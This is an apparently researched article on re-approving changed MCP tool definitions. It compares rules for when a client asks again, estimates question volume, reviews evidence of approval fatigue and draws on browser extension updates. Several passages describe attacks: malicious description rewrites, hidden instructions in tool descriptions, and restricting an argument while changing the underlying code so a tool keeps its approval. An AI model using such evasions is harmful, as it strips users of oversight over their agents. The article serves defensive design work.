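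The 84 flagged changes came from only six servers, and two of those servers accounted for 62 of them. One server, which automates mobile phones, added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools.

A larger study, *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), also found frequent changes. It compared 9,273 versions of 515 npm servers. By the latest version, the servers had modified 32.5% of their original tools and dropped another 22.1%. The six most common kinds of change were the same among remote servers on the hosting platform Smithery, but new optional arguments and rewritten argument descriptions were more prominent there. Additions like Desktop Commander's `shell` are therefore probably common on remote servers too, which Ameur and colleagues didn't cover.

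Studies of the official MCP registry measure changes to server entries, which contain a server's description, packages and web address but no tool definitions. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found that 51.1% of servers with more than one version had changed their entry. These were only about 21% of all servers in the registry, because most had published only one version. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed entries for 89 days. Three quarters of those with enough observations never changed, while the 5% that changed most accounted for 61% of the changes. If tool definitions follow a similar pattern, most users would rarely be asked about a changed tool, but a few would be asked often.

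### Widening as a comparison of sets

If A is the set of calls that an input schema accepts, two tests describe any change to it:

```
old calls still work:  A(old) ⊆ A(new)
the change widens:     A(new) ⊄ A(old)
```

The first line means that the new schema accepts every call the old one did. The second means that the new schema accepts at least one call that the old one rejected. Suppose a user has approved a tool called `deploy`, which installs a program in one of two environments:

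```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "env": { "enum": ["test", "staging"] }
  },
  "required": ["env"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

This schema accepts exactly two calls, one for `test` and one for `staging`. An update could change that set in several ways:

| Update | What the new schema accepts | Do old calls still work? | Is it a widening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds `production` | `test`, `staging`, `production` | Yes | Yes |
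| Removes `staging` | `test` | No | No |
| Replaces `staging` with `production` | `test`, `production` | No | Yes |
| Removes the `additionalProperties` line | `test` or `staging`, with any extra arguments | Yes | Yes |
| Rewrites the description | `test`, `staging` | Yes | No |

Two of these updates let the model deploy to `production`, but only one of them breaks old calls.

Comparing sets of accepted inputs misses new arguments in schemas that never had the `additionalProperties` line. Such a schema already accepts any extra argument, so declaring a new `webhookUrl` doesn't enlarge the set. The declaration still matters a great deal in practice, because the model was unlikely to use an undeclared argument.

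A change in default values can also alter what a call does. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) reports that the same request to create a repository, giving only its name, produced a private repository in version 1.4.0 of GitHub's MCP server but a public one in version 1.3.0. If the operator went back to the older version, a call meant to create a private repository could publish the user's code.

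Ameur and colleagues' rule therefore also covers calls that omit an argument, and it requires asking the user if a declared default changes or disappears. Comparing sets alone would have kept the approval in 22 cases where their rule required asking. They judged 7 of these to be widenings and couldn't decide the other 15. Neither method detects a default that exists only in the server's code.

### Four rules for asking again

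Ameur and colleagues counted how many questions different rules would have produced over the sampled releases. Each question concerns one tool present in both releases of a pair.

| When the client asks | Questions | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 | Changed code behind the same definition |
| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 | The above, plus 807 changes to descriptions or titles alone |
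| Only changes that break old calls | 617 | Changed code, changes to descriptions alone, and all 412 widenings that keep old calls valid |
| Only changes that may widen the tool | 645 | Changed code, changes to descriptions alone, and changes that only restrict the tool |

The rule about broken calls leads to the fewest questions, but many of them are about the wrong changes. Under this rule, the client would ask the user about the removal of `staging`, which the user would discover anyway when a call failed, but not about the addition of `production`. The widening rule leads to 28 more questions and catches all 412 of the changes that the rule about broken calls lets through.

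An attacker could rewrite a description, as in the WhatsApp attack. One who knew the widening rule could also restrict an argument slightly while changing the code behind it, and the tool would keep its approval. A client that asked for approval again after any change would at least alert the user that something was different.

Combining the widening rule with a question about every changed description would have raised at least about 1,450 questions (645 plus 807) and no more than 2,004. Asking about descriptions would therefore undo most of the widening rule's reduction in questions. To ask fewer questions, a client could have software screen new descriptions for hidden instructions, as Microsoft 365 Copilot does, and ask the user only about the suspicious ones, although some harmful changes would not look suspicious.

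### A month with five servers

The study covers 21 months, so a rough monthly estimate for someone with five average servers under the widening rule is:

```
645 questions ÷ 39 servers ÷ 21 months × 5 servers ≈ 3.9 a month
```

The same calculation for the other rules, and for each group of servers separately, gives:

| When the client asks | Five average servers | Five official servers | Five third-party servers |
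|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 12.2 | 1.0 | 34.7 |
| Any change to the input schema | 7.3 | 0.8 | 20.3 |
| Only changes that break old calls | 3.8 | 0.2 | 10.9 |
| Only changes that may widen the tool | 3.9 | 0.4 | 11.1 |

The servers also added 907 new tools during the study, or about 5.5 a month for five average servers, and all four rules require approval for each new tool.

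The averages hide large differences between servers. Someone who used the phone-automation server could get dozens of questions at once and then none for months. If a server changed the same tool three times between two sampled releases, the study counts one change, but a user who installed every release might have to answer three questions. Dividing by 21 months also makes the estimate too low for servers that first appeared during that period.

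The client could show fewer dialogs by grouping its questions into one dialog per release. The 45 packages from which the researchers drew their sample published 1,856 releases, so five average servers release about ten updates a month. A user with five such servers would therefore see at most about ten dialogs a month, even under the strictest rule. Many releases would need no dialog, since no existing tool had changed its definition in at least 228 of the 337 official pairs.

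These figures are weak evidence about servers in general, because the researchers didn't choose their sample at random. They left out remote servers and servers that require a real login to list their tools.

### Whether people would read the question

Asking again makes sense because the user approved something narrower than what the tool can now do and is unlikely to learn of the change any other way. The main objection is that people approve requests without reading them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. They refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

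Anthropic published these results to justify making its automated review, auto mode, the default. The testers also worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, surveys by university researchers describe similar habits.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The most common type, at 36%, was access to the internet, outside services and connected tools, which is the category closest to MCP. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not significantly more careful about its actions.

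Warning people about the risks may not make them review actions more closely. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47.7% of 107 software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Some people stop the prompts altogether by turning on automatic approval. Users had done this in 80 of the 290 reports of file problems involving agents examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026).

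This evidence is a strong argument against asking before every call, but a weaker one against asking when a tool changes. Yao and colleagues' calculations also suggest that asking before every call would produce many needless dialogs. Anthropic writes that ordinary prompts can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, whereas the widening rule would add about four questions a month for five average servers. A rare question may also get more attention, since 63.6% of practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they checked unexpected requests more carefully.

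Rarity alone probably isn't enough to make users notice a changed tool. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands. Users could easily miss a changed tool too if its dialog looked like every other dialog.

Clients could help people by showing them what they are deciding about. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, while previews of the exact changes appear mainly with file edits. For a changed tool, the client could show a similar preview that marks the `shell` argument as new. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may often reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach, but they evidently read many of the plans.

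Ameur and colleagues didn't test their questions on users, so nobody knows how many of the 645 questions users would consider unnecessary. They warn that even this number could lead people to approve without reading. A client that adopts the widening rule should therefore at least group the questions by release, so that users don't have to click "allow" 37 times when an update changes 37 tools.

### How browsers handle extension updates

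Browser makers faced the same problem with extensions, the add-on programs that block advertisements or manage passwords. An extension can update itself long after the user installed it, and the new version may require more access.

Chrome asks users to approve an extension update only when it increases the extension's access. According to Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, which documents the open-source code behind Chrome, the browser keeps a record of every permission the user has granted an extension and not revoked. When an update arrives, Chrome compares the update's requested permissions with that record. If the new version needs more, Chrome disables the extension and notifies the user, who can accept the new permissions and turn it back on.

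The comparison resembles the widening rule. An extension with access to all of Google's sites can add Google Maps without Chrome asking the user, who has already granted something broader. Chrome also leaves out of the comparison permissions classed as relatively harmless, such as storing data. It compares an update with everything the user has granted, so an extension can drop a permission in one version and restore it in a later one without Chrome asking the same user again.

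Firefox once lacked part of this check. In 2018, a user reported in *Extensions shouldn't prompt for new permissions that are included in existing permissions* that Firefox had asked for permission to give Privacy Badger access to Twitter, though the extension could already access every site. Mozilla's *Extensions in Firefox 77* (2020) acknowledged that repeated prompts can overwhelm users. Firefox now has a list of permissions that don't trigger a prompt.

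Developers also lose users when they ask for approval again. In *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, Maddock describes an update that needed access to website settings such as cookies and the camera. Chrome disabled the extension until users agreed, and 50,000 of them left within a few days, compared with about 700 on an average day. Losses like this give developers a reason to request less. In *Requesting the right permissions*, Mozilla advises them to avoid unnecessary permissions and to ask for some only when the user first tries the feature that needs them.

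An MCP server's developer could similarly put a new capability in a separate tool. Users who wanted it would approve the new tool, and everyone else could keep using the old one without seeing another approval prompt.

Permission changes are easier to handle in browsers in one respect, because browser makers write the list of permissions. Chrome can therefore explain what each permission allows in a standard warning. An MCP client gets argument names and descriptions from the server. It can detect that a tool accepts more than before, but it can't reliably determine whether the new argument sets a ticket's priority or sends the ticket to a stranger, so under the widening rule the client asks about both by default.

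If the user refuses, Chrome leaves the extension disabled, while Firefox keeps the previous version working. A client could follow Firefox's approach for a local server by keeping the old package. With a remote server, the operator has already replaced the old version, so the client can only hide the changed tool or limit the model to calls that fit the schema the user approved.
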